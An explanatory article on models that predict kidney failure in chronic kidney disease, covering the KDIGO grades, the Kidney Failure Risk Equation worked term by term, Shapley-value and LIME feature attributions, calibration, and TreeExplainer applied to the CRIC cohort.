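# Explaining machine learning models that predict kidney failure in chronic kidney disease

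## Kidney failure, risk models and feature attributions

Chronic kidney disease (CKD) is lasting damage to the kidneys or a lasting loss of their function. About 9% of adults worldwide have it, according to *Referral criteria for chronic kidney disease*, and only a few of them reach kidney failure, the stage at which a patient needs dialysis or a transplant. To help doctors identify these patients early, researchers build models that estimate each patient's risk from laboratory values, diagnoses and other records. Many recent models come with an explanation, usually a score for each input that shows how much it raised or lowered the patient's estimated risk.

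### The disease and its grades

The kidneys filter waste out of the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma they clear each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually calculate an estimate (eGFR) from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, can make the estimate more accurate. Damaged filters also let the protein albumin leak into the urine, which is called albuminuria. Laboratories report it as the albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR), in milligrams of albumin per gram of creatinine.

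The usual grading system comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an organisation founded in 2003 that writes guidelines for kidney medicine. KDIGO (2024) defines CKD as an abnormality of kidney structure or function that has lasted at least three months and has implications for health. The G grades follow the filtration rate:

| Grade | eGFR (ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface) | KDIGO's description |
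|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90 or more | Normal or high |
| G2 | 60–89 | Mildly decreased |
| G3a | 45–59 | Mildly to moderately decreased |
| G3b | 30–44 | Moderately to severely decreased |
| G4 | 15–29 | Severely decreased |
| G5 | Below 15 | Kidney failure |

The albuminuria grades are A1 for an ACR below 30 mg/g, A2 for 30 to 300 mg/g, and A3 for anything higher. A patient in G1 or G2 with an A1 result has CKD only if there is another sign of kidney damage. The G5 label, "kidney failure", can mislead because a person may live for some time at an eGFR of 12 without dialysis. Most prediction studies define the outcome as the start of dialysis or a transplant, so a patient in G5 may not have reached it.

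The two grades together place a patient on the KDIGO heat map, a colour-coded chart that shows risk relative to people without CKD. The chart is a poor guide to an individual's risk of kidney failure, which can differ by up to 4000% between two people in the same square. The cause of the disease, age, other illnesses and social circumstances also affect that risk. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes some patients whose disease progresses slowly and others who lose kidney function rapidly.

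Measurements of eGFR and ACR also vary from test to test. KDIGO advises investigating a change in eGFR when it exceeds 20%, and a rise in ACR when the value doubles, because smaller changes fall within ordinary biological and laboratory variation. A model uses whatever value the laboratory reported, so a patient's risk estimate and its explanation can differ between two visits with no change in the kidneys.

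### Decisions that depend on risk

KDIGO's *Summary of recommendation statements and practice points* (2024) recommends that clinicians estimate the absolute risk of kidney failure in grades G3 to G5 with an externally validated equation, meaning one that researchers have tested on patients from outside the group in which they developed it. That recommendation carries the top grade, 1A. The thresholds for acting on the estimate have weaker backing. They are "practice points", which express the consensus of the guideline's working group and carry no evidence grade:

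- A five-year risk of 3–5% can prompt referral to a kidney specialist.
- A two-year risk above 10% can mark the time for multidisciplinary care, in which nurses, dietitians, pharmacists and social workers join the specialist.
- A two-year risk above 40% can start the preparation for dialysis or transplantation, including teaching the patient about the options and planning access to the bloodstream.

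In each case, KDIGO says the estimate should be used alongside eGFR and other clinical considerations. It also warns that equations developed for G3 to G5 may not be valid in G1 and G2.

Planning has to begin well before the kidneys fail, because a patient needs time to learn about the treatments, choose one and, for dialysis, obtain a working access. *Patient Care Gaps Prior to Maintenance Dialysis Initiation* reports that in Ontario, a two-year kidney failure risk of at least 10%, or an eGFR below 15, makes a patient eligible for a multidisciplinary clinic, ideally at least a year before dialysis starts. Referring patients too freely also causes problems. Many referrals are for people at low risk of kidney failure, as *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* notes, and small changes in the criteria can lengthen waiting times for everyone.

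Predicted risk affects treatment less directly. KDIGO bases its drug recommendations mostly on eGFR, ACR and the presence of diabetes or heart failure. It recommends SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs first developed for diabetes, for adults with CKD whose eGFR is at least 20 and whose ACR is at least 200 mg/g, whatever a risk equation predicts. But the absolute benefit depends on the patient's initial risk. If a drug cut the risk of kidney failure by 30% in everyone, it would prevent kidney failure in 12 of every 100 patients whose risk was 40%, and in fewer than one of every 100 whose risk was 2%. KDIGO's *CKD Evaluation and Management* page lists the 2024 guideline as the current global standard and says the treatment chapter is being revised.

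### How researchers build and test a model

Researchers build a prediction model from past patient records. For each patient, they choose a date, often a clinic visit, and take the features (the model's inputs) from an observation window that ends on that date. They label the patient a progressor if kidney failure occurred within a set horizon after the date, such as two or five years. The features should not include information from after the date, such as a booking for dialysis-access surgery made a week later. The booking would predict dialysis very well, but it would not be available when the model is used to make a prediction.

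Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) followed this pattern in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using a US cohort of CKD patients. For each visit, they determined whether the patient progressed within four years to end-stage renal disease (ESRD), an older name for kidney failure. They used 64% of the visits to train the model (the training set), 16% to choose settings such as the depth of the decision trees (the validation set), and 20% to measure performance (the test set). All visits by the same patient should go into the same set; otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the training cases, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

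Death complicates the labels because it is a competing risk, an event that rules out the predicted one. For example, an 84-year-old man in grade G4 who dies of a heart attack in the first year can no longer develop kidney failure in the fourth. KDIGO treats predicting death as a separate task, and for conversations about the goals of care it refers clinicians to all-cause mortality models developed in people with CKD.

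Studies often report performance as AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who progressed to kidney failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines recall (the share of patients who progressed that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged patients who progressed) across all risk thresholds for flagging a patient.

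AUROC and AUPRC can diverge when the outcome is rare. In a cohort of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 progress, suppose one model raises an alarm for 40 of the 50 and for 95 of the others. About 30% of its alarms are correct. A second model catches the same 40 but raises 190 false alarms, so its precision is only 17%. The false positive rate, which the AUROC uses, rises from 10% to 20%. That looks like a modest change, but a clinic would see 95 more patients unnecessarily. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of progressors, here 0.05, so AUPRC values from cohorts with different event rates are not directly comparable.

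Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed outcomes, which neither measure checks. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should progress. *Individualized Prediction of Recurrence Following Uterine-Preserving Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* describes the two usual summaries of calibration, the intercept and the slope. The intercept should be near zero, and a value far from zero means that predictions are too high or too low overall. The slope should be near one. Predictions are too extreme if it is lower and too moderate if it is higher.

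A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. In *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. This didn't harm the ranking of patients, but the calibration intercept was −1.02 in the full cohort, which means the predicted risks were too high on average. If a kidney model had the same error for every patient, it would give a two-year risk of 10% to a patient whose true risk was about 4%, and 10% is the level at which Ontario opens its multidisciplinary clinics to patients. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* accordingly puts calibration and clinical usefulness before explanation.

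### Feature attributions and the Shapley value

A feature attribution is a number for one feature in one prediction, and it measures how much that feature moved the output from a reference value. The reference is usually the average prediction over some group of patients, the reference population. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, call SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) probably the state-of-the-art method. SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model, the features take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the rule as

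$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $d$ is their number. $S$ is any set of features, possibly empty, that does not include $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ take the patient's values and the rest are unknown. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$, and the sum runs over every possible $S$. The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ would come before $i$ if the features were revealed in random order. The attribution is therefore the average change in output from revealing feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

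Two features are enough to see the rule at work. Suppose the average predicted risk in the reference population is 5%. For one patient, filling in only the low eGFR gives 15%, filling in only the high albuminuria gives 10%, and filling in both gives 30%. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

| Order | Points from eGFR | Points from albuminuria |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
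| Albuminuria first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

The attributions are 15 percentage points for eGFR and 10 for albuminuria, which add up to the 25-point difference between this patient and the average. The attributions always add up to this difference. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never changes the result receives nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's shares combine in the same way.

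Low eGFR alone adds 10 points, and high albuminuria alone adds 5. Having both adds another 10 points, which the rule splits evenly, giving 15 for low eGFR and 10 for high albuminuria. A reader who sees only these two totals cannot tell how much of each comes from the combination.

The attributions also depend on the reference population. If the reference group included only patients with the same low eGFR, the starting point would be 15%. eGFR would receive zero points because it no longer distinguishes the patient from the group, and albuminuria would receive the remaining 15, although the model and the prediction would be unchanged. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both sets of attributions are valid but make different comparisons, so they want every study to state its reference population.

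The number of values of $v$ required doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to more than a million for 20. Software therefore samples the sets of features or, for models made of decision trees, uses a fast exact algorithm. The attributions also depend on how the software defines "unknown" when features are correlated.

### Log-odds

Many models calculate in log-odds, and their explanations usually stay on that scale. For an event with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A risk of 5% is −2.94 in log-odds and a risk of 30% is −0.85. Converting the four risks in the example to log-odds and applying the same rule gives +1.28 for eGFR and +0.82 for albuminuria, which add up to the difference of 2.10.

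These numbers are in log-odds, not percentage points, so adding 1.28 multiplies the odds by about 3.6. That raises a patient's risk from 5% to 16%, from 0.5% to only 1.8%, or from 50% to 78%. Equal bars on two patients' charts can therefore represent very different changes in risk. The scale also affects how strongly the features appear to interact. In the example, the extra effect of having both is 10 of the 25 percentage points on the risk scale, but only 0.14 of 2.10 on the log-odds scale.

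Real software averages the log-odds themselves, rather than converting the finished averages as this illustration does, and that average generally differs from the log-odds of the average risk. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) concludes that attributions for the same model on the two scales therefore start from different reference points and cannot be compared, although the disagreement shrinks when the variance is low. Recalibrating a model after fitting it creates another discrepancy. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, the attributions describe the output before recalibration, so they do not add up to the probability that a clinician would receive.

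Published bar charts often rank features for the whole group by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's attributions over many patients, ignoring sign. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* cautions that these averages are not probabilities, odds ratios or causal effects.

### LIME and disagreement between methods

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates random variations of a patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original record, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. Di Martino and Delmastro point out that these coefficients can be unstable or misrepresent what the original model computes, because the variations are random and the original model may be far from linear even close to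 the patient's record.

Different feature attribution methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Methods that use different reference values or treat absent features differently calculate different quantities, so Sarpong and Commey do not take this disagreement as proof that some of the methods are wrong.

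### Three questions a reader may bring

A clinician who reads "eGFR: +15 points" may take it to mean that the model used eGFR, that eGFR predicts the disease, or that treating eGFR would change the outcome.

The Shapley value comes closest to showing what the model used. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model's calculation, whether or not the model is right about the disease. The value is still easy to misread. In the worked example, the patient's eGFR has an attribution of 15 points, but withdrawing it while keeping the albuminuria would lower the prediction by 20 points, from 30% to 10%. A faithful attribution is nevertheless useful in practice. If a patient's predicted risk is just above the 10% threshold and most of the excess comes from one surprising ACR result, it is sensible to repeat the urine test.

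A model may poorly reflect what predicts the disease in patients. In the endometrial cancer study, one model built on inflammation markers ranked patients no better than chance. Its SHAP values still formed an orderly list with one marker at the top, and the study warns against reading biological relevance into that list.

Even when a model works, the features it uses can differ from the features related to the outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they calculated Shapley values in a way that ignores correlations between features, BMI received zero, which correctly describes the model. When they used the known features to estimate the unknown ones, BMI received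 credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard both results as legitimate. An auditor of the model needs the first, while the second is more useful to a scientist looking for leads about the disease.

Neither calculation shows what would happen if a doctor changed something. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a small diabetes example in which eating a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative attribution, although it does not protect against the disease. The attribution is negative because the breakfast could explain a high glucose reading, which makes that reading weaker evidence of diabetes. Sarpong and Commey hold that one of the most common misuses of attributions is to interpret them causally, and that a causal claim needs a separate, explicit causal model.

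Reading a feature attribution as causal could harm patients with kidney disease. Drugs that protect the kidneys over the long term, such as SGLT2 inhibitors, often lower eGFR in the first weeks of treatment because they reduce the pressure inside the kidney's filters. A model given the lower eGFR will tend to predict a higher risk and attribute the increase to eGFR. A doctor who took this as a sign that the drug was harming the kidneys might stop it, but KDIGO advises that early falls of less than 20–30% are expected, usually reverse, and do not call for a change of treatment.

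## The Kidney Failure Risk Equation

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation (KFRE) estimates the probability that a patient with CKD will start dialysis or receive a transplant within two or five years. The standard version uses four features: age, sex, eGFR and ACR. *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity* (Walker, Carrero and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used and validated model of its kind. Anyone can compute it with a pocket calculator, so it is a good first case for checking what an attribution means.

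### Development and testing

Tangri, Stevens and colleagues (2011), in *A Predictive Model for Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease to Kidney Failure*, developed the equation in 3,449 Canadian patients, of whom 386 reached kidney failure. They tested it in another 4,942 patients, of whom 1,177 did. All the patients had an eGFR between 10 and 59 and had been referred to a kidney specialist. They used Cox regression, which models the hazard, the rate of kidney failure among patients who are still alive and have not yet reached it. Each feature multiplies the hazard by some factor, so the features' effects add on a logarithmic scale.

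Their most accurate version had eight variables, the four above plus blood levels of calcium, phosphate, bicarbonate and albumin. Its C statistic, a form of the AUROC for patients with different lengths of follow-up, was 0.917 in the development cohort and 0.841 in the validation cohort. Its advantage over the four-variable version was modest. In stage 4 disease, the confidence interval for the improvement in classifying patients included zero.

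Five years later, Tangri, Grams and colleagues (2016), in *Multinational assessment of accuracy of equations for predicting risk of kidney failure*, tested the equation in 31 cohorts from over 30 countries, with 721,357 patients and 23,829 cases of kidney failure. The four-variable version had an overall C statistic of 0.90 at two years and 0.88 at five, with similar results across age groups, races, and patients with and without diabetes. These results come from fewer patients than the total suggests, because many had never had a urine test and only 267,479 had all four variables. In the largest cohort, of US veterans, only 8% of patients had all four.

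The predicted risks were too high in some cohorts outside North America. Lowering the baseline risk there by 32.9% at two years and 16.5% at five years improved the predictions in most of those cohorts. The researchers also re-estimated all the coefficients across the cohorts, but the new equation ranked patients no better than the original.

### One patient, term by term

The supplement to Tangri and colleagues (2016) gives the four-variable equation in full. It first adds up four terms:

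$$\begin{aligned} L ={} & -0.2201\,(\text{age}/10 - 7.036) + 0.2467\,(\text{male} - 0.5642) \\ & - 0.5567\,(\text{eGFR}/5 - 7.222) + 0.4510\,(\ln \text{ACR} - 5.137) \end{aligned}$$

and then converts the sum into a risk:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\,\exp(L)}$$

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and ACR is in mg/g. The numbers subtracted in the brackets are reference means from the original study: an age of 70.36, 56.42% men, an eGFR of 36.11, and a log ACR that corresponds to 170 mg/g. $S_0$ is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient with these average values avoids kidney failure for the whole period. The original five-year value is 0.9240, so this patient's five-year risk is 7.6%.

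Take a man of 65 with an eGFR of 30 and an ACR of 300 mg/g:

| Feature | Scaled value | Reference mean | Coefficient | Term | Effect on hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age/10 | 6.5 | 7.036 | −0.2201 | +0.1180 | × 1.13 |
| Male | 1 | 0.5642 | +0.2467 | +0.1075 | × 1.11 |
| eGFR/5 | 6 | 7.222 | −0.5567 | +0.6803 | × 1.97 |
| ln ACR | 5.704 | 5.137 | +0.4510 | +0.2556 | × 1.29 |
| Sum $L$ | | | | +1.1614 | × 3.19 |

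His hazard is 3.19 times that of the average patient, and his five-year risk is $1 - 0.9240^{3.19}$, or 22.3%. Most of the excess comes from his eGFR.

The supplement also gives regional values of $S_0$. The same man's five-year risk is 28.7% with the value for North America, 0.8996, and 18.9% with the value for the rest of the world, 0.9365. His four terms are identical in all three calculations, so a chart of them would not show a doctor which of the three risks is right. The regional value is not clearly the better choice even in North America, where it slightly increased the five-year prediction error.

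### The terms are Shapley values

On the log-hazard scale, each of the four terms is also the feature's Shapley value, provided that the published means are the reference. To see why, let $v(S)$ be the value of $L$ when the features in the set $S$ take the patient's values and all the others stay at their means. A feature at its mean contributes zero, so $v(S)$ is the sum of the terms for the features in $S$. Revealing feature $i$ therefore always adds the same amount:

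$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, $x_i$ the patient's scaled value and $m_i$ the mean. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of revealing the features. Since the change is the same in every order, the average is the term itself. SHAP software would return +0.6803 for this man's eGFR, which a doctor can read straight off the equation.

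As with any Shapley value, the result depends on the scale. In percentage points of five-year risk, the values are 8.5 for eGFR, 3.3 for ACR, 1.5 for age and 1.4 for sex, which add up to the 14.7-point difference between this man and the average patient. A method that accounts for correlations would also shift some credit between eGFR and ACR.

The size of each term also depends on the reference population. Bundó-Luque, Cunillera-Puértolas and colleagues (2025), in *Recalibrating the kidney failure risk equation for a Mediterranean European population*, studied 165,371 primary care patients in Catalonia with a mean age of 78.1 and a mean eGFR of 47.3. Measured from those means, the man's eGFR term would be 1.93 instead of 0.68, and his age term 0.29 instead of 0.12, but his predicted risk would not change.

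Faithfulness is therefore not in doubt for this model. A doctor can also use the equation to recalculate the risk when a value changes, which a list of attributions does not allow. If a repeat urine test showed an ACR of 100 mg/g instead of 300, the man's five-year risk would fall from 22.3% to 14.3%. Like an attribution, though, this recalculation doesn't show how a drug that lowered albuminuria would affect his risk.

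### The negative sign on age

The coefficient for age is negative, and each additional ten years multiplies the hazard by 0.80. With the same eGFR and ACR, the man in the example would have a five-year risk of 32% if he were 45 and 15% if he were 85. The coefficient compares people of different ages who have the same test results today. It does not describe what happens as one person grows older, so it does not mean that age protects the kidneys.

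Tangri and colleagues give three likely reasons for the sign. A patient whose eGFR falls to 30 at age 75 has usually lost kidney function more slowly than one who reached 30 at 45. Older patients are also more likely to die of something else before their kidneys fail. Some choose conservative care, treatment without dialysis or a transplant, so they never count as cases of kidney failure in these studies.

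The first reason is that people whose disease progresses quickly tend to reach dialysis in middle age, so a study that recruits patients who are not yet on dialysis will find few of them among its 75-year-olds.

The Catalan study makes it possible to judge roughly how much each reason matters, because Bundó-Luque and colleagues re-estimated the equation in several ways:

| Version | Age coefficient | Hazard multiplier per ten years |
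|---|---|---|
| Published equation | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| Refitted, patients leave the calculation when they die | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Refitted, death as a competing risk | −0.83 | 0.44 |
| As above, but also counting grade G5 without dialysis | −0.66 | 0.52 |

Treating death as a competing risk makes the coefficient more negative, from −0.67 to −0.83, so early death accounts for part of its size, but most of it is present without that adjustment. Counting patients in grade G5 who never had dialysis as having kidney failure weakens it to −0.66. This fits the third reason, since the wider outcome includes people who chose conservative care or whose doctors never offered anything else.

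It is less clear why age counts so much more in Catalonia than in the Canadian data. Bundó-Luque and colleagues suggest that people there live longer and that the health system may give younger patients priority for dialysis. Referral could also contribute. The Canadian patients had all seen a specialist. If family doctors refer very old patients mainly when their disease is clearly getting worse, the difference in risk between old and young patients will be smaller in a specialist clinic than in the population.

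Diabetes shows even more clearly why a coefficient's sign should not be read as a biological effect. A six-variable version of the equation adds diabetes and hypertension, and its original coefficient for diabetes is −0.1475, which would mean that diabetes lowers the risk. When Tangri and colleagues re-estimated the coefficient across the international cohorts, it became +0.3018. For the same patient, a perfectly faithful attribution would have shown diabetes as protective in the original model and harmful in the re-estimated one.

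### Death and miscalibration

The Cox regression that Tangri and colleagues used censors patients who die, removing them from the calculation on the day of death. The predicted risk is therefore the probability of kidney failure assuming the patient does not die of something else first. This assumption hardly matters for a 50-year-old, but it can matter a great deal for an 85-year-old.

*The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (Hundemer, Tangri and colleagues, 2021) compared predicted and observed outcomes at a clinic for advanced CKD in Ottawa. Among patients aged 80 or over, the equation overestimated the risk of kidney failure by 7.6 percentage points at two years and 24.7 points at five years. About 36% of them reached kidney failure and 55% died first. Among patients under 60, only 7% died before kidney failure within five years, and predicted and observed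 risk did not differ significantly. The equation still ranked patients by risk acceptably at every age.

In Catalonia, too, the published equation ranked patients well, with a C statistic of 0.932, but overestimated their risk. Adjusting only the baseline survival made the overestimation worse. Refitting all the coefficients with death as a competing risk raised the C statistic to 0.950 and reduced the overestimation, although the confidence intervals for the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, still overlapped. Refitting lowers the predicted risk for some patients and raises it for others. For an 85-year-old man with an eGFR of 30 and an ACR of 300, the refitted equation gives a five-year risk of 6.0%, compared with 12.6% from the published version for countries outside North America. For the 65-year-old man in the example, it gives 28.0%, compared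 with 18.9%.

The equation can also underestimate risk. Walker and colleagues tested a version calibrated for the UK in people with multimorbidity, defined as two or more long-term conditions besides CKD. In UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort, 1.75 times as many of these people reached kidney failure within five years as the equation predicted. In Stockholm the ratio was 1.05. The UK Biobank result may not generalize to ordinary clinics, because people could qualify for the study on cystatin C alone and the average eGFR from creatinine was 65.6, above the range for which Tangri and colleagues developed the equation.

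Walker and colleagues then refitted the equation on the Stockholm cohort, using the same four variables and treating death as a competing risk. The ratio of observed to predicted cases became 0.98 for people with multimorbidity in both cohorts. For people without multimorbidity, it was 0.79 in UK Biobank and 0.83 in Stockholm, so the new version overestimated their risk.

### Use in clinics

International guidelines still recommend the equation for deciding on referral and for preparing patients for dialysis or a transplant, according to *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (2026). That study found an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 in 27,125 people in Stockholm, regardless of which common formula was used to calculate eGFR. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a five-year risk of 5% as one criterion for considering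 referral. *Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula* (2026), a study from Spain, examined the two-year version as an aid to planning dialysis.

Hospitals are also building the calculation into their software. As of October 2026, a tool called Treat CKD at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) computes the equation inside the health record. With automatic reporting, each new creatinine or urine result can give doctors a new risk estimate. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* accounts for this by treating every test as a separate record, assuming that doctors would act on the latest estimate regardless of earlier ones.

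Software can only calculate a risk for patients who have had a urine test. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (2026) uses the records of 116,158 adults in Stockholm to develop an equation that replaces the urine ACR with information health systems already hold, such as diabetes, atrial fibrillation, earlier acute kidney injury and the recent fall in eGFR. It is another Cox equation, with ten predictors and a C statistic of 0.941 in the development cohort.

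In 2016, Tangri and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence that any of these calculations improved patients' health, and they called for randomised trials. The evidence Bundó-Luque and colleagues cite for risk-based referral is that it can improve access to care by shortening waiting times and helping high-risk patients reach a specialist.

### Comparisons with machine learning

*Predicting the risks of kidney failure and death in adults* (2024) presents the strongest direct challenge to the KFRE, a model called KDpredict. KDpredict is a "super learner", which tries several regression models and machine learning algorithms and selects those with the lowest prediction error. The researchers trained it on 67,942 Canadians in grades G3b and G4, and tested it in Denmark and Scotland. On an index that combines ranking and calibration, where higher is better, KDpredict scored 27.8% in Denmark,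 against 18.1% for the KFRE, and 30.5% in Scotland, against 14.2%.

For a man of 80 with an eGFR of 30 and an ACR of 100 mg/g, the KFRE gives a five-year risk of 10%, twice the NICE threshold for referral. KDpredict gives him a 2% risk of kidney failure and a 57% risk of death, which would probably lead to a very different conversation with him. Even so, Diabetes on the Net, a website for health professionals, advises them to keep to the NICE threshold for referral and to use KDpredict to inform discussions with older people.

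It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from machine learning. KDpredict can run on the same four variables as the KFRE, but it uses a different algorithm, accounts for death, and was trained on a population in which people died about ten times as often as they reached kidney failure. The Catalan and Stockholm refits show that an ordinary equation also improves when researchers account for death and refit it to such a population.

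Other comparisons are too small to support firm conclusions. In *Machine Learning Improves Upon Clinicians' Prediction of End Stage Kidney Disease* (2022), the test set had 49 patients, five of whom reached kidney failure within two years. The new model identified three of the five. The KFRE, which could not be calculated for some patients because of missing data, identified one of four. One more correct prediction by either model would have changed the comparison considerably.

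The choice of patients can also favour the newer model. In *Machine learning to predict end stage kidney disease in chronic kidney disease*, Bai, Su and colleagues (2022) compared five algorithms with the KFRE in 748 patients. They trained and tested the algorithms by cross-validation within that cohort, whereas the KFRE came from Canadian patients. This gives the algorithms an advantage unrelated to their form, because they have already learned the local event rate. A review from July 2026, *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, adds that studies of CKD progression define their outcomes in very different ways and that few have tested their models prospectively on outside patients.

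### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining complex models after the fact. She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because one that reproduced the model's calculation exactly would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether the next patient is among the 10% for whom it is wrong.

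This applies most directly to explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. Shapley values are better in one respect, because they add up exactly to the prediction. But they summarize only one prediction, so a doctor cannot use them to work out what the model would predict if the ACR were 100, whereas recalculating the KFRE with that value takes a minute.

Rudin's second claim is that readable models often predict as well as black boxes, or nearly as well, on structured data with meaningful features, such as laboratory values and diagnoses, although many people assume they must be less accurate. Her theoretical reason is that when a dataset allows many models with nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers who can read their model also notice and fix mistakes in the data, which can make the final version more accurate. She therefore proposes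 that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

Kidney research offers her some support. The July 2026 review describes a comparison of nine models in which logistic regression, the simplest of the standard methods, had the highest AUROC. The models predicted proteinuria, a stand-in for disease progression, so the result doesn't directly apply to kidney failure.

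The four-variable KFRE uses only age, sex, eGFR and ACR, so it leaves out a lot of relevant information. Suppose two men of 65 both have an eGFR of 30 and an ACR of 300 mg/g. One has had the same results for eight years, and the other had an eGFR of 50 last spring. The KFRE gives both men a risk of 22.3%, but a kidney specialist would worry more about the second. Repeated tests, prescriptions, clinic notes and biopsy images collected over years contain information that the equation omits, and a complex model may find patterns in them that people would not think to include in an equation.

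However, a model can use richer data without being complex. The albuminuria-free equation from Stockholm includes the recent fall in eGFR and is still a sum that a doctor can read. Models that add up one curve per feature can also capture nonlinear effects while keeping the calculation visible. Complex models are easier to justify for free text and images, because a single word or pixel means little by itself. For tables of laboratory values, a fair test would compare the complex model with an equation refitted on the same patients, using the same features and treating death as a competing risk.

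## Boosted trees on the CRIC cohort

Each term in the Kidney Failure Risk Equation is already a Shapley value, so a doctor can read the explanation off the formula, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such terms. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues released TreeExplainer, a method that quickly calculates Shapley values for tree models, and tried it on medical problems including CKD. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020.

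Lundberg and colleagues took their kidney data from the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC), a long-running US study of people with CKD. The data covered 3,939 participants and 10,745 visits, with 333 features per visit. They used gradient-boosted trees to predict whether kidney failure would follow within four years. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether creatinine is above 2 mg/dl, and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same score. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their scores.

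The CRIC model was a demonstration and is now mainly of historical interest, but TreeExplainer is still in everyday use. In April 2026, *A Risk-Oriented and Explainable Hierarchical AI Framework for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* applied it to tree models that detect CKD, then used the average size of each feature's attributions as a weight in a risk assessment system. This weighting is doubtful, because the averages discard the direction of each effect and change with the mix of patients. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol*, a September 2026 study, is more careful. It resampled patients to check whether the ranking of features held, and interpreted the attributions only as a description of the model.

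### How TreeExplainer works

For most models, software has to estimate the average output by sampling when only some features are known. TreeExplainer's original algorithm calculates this average from the tree itself. It follows the patient's branch at splits on known features, and at other splits it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

Take a tree with two splits. Creatinine is low at 60% of the training visits, and the tree gives these a risk of 10%. The other 40% go on to a split on urine protein. Half of them have low urine protein and get a risk of 20%, and half have high urine protein and get 60%. For a patient with high values on both tests, the algorithm finds:

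| Known features | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 | 22% |
| Creatinine | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 | 40% |
| Urine protein | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 | 30% |
| Both | | 60% |

Creatinine adds 18 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its attribution is the mean, 24. Urine protein adds 8 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its attribution is 14. The two attributions add up to 38 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

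With 333 features, there are too many sets of known features to go through each one this way. But each path through a tree involves only a few features, so TreeExplainer can go down each tree once and track what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf, without listing the sets. The computation grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, rather than doubling with every feature. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so the software can treat the trees one at a time and add up the results, which for a boosted model are usually in log-odds.

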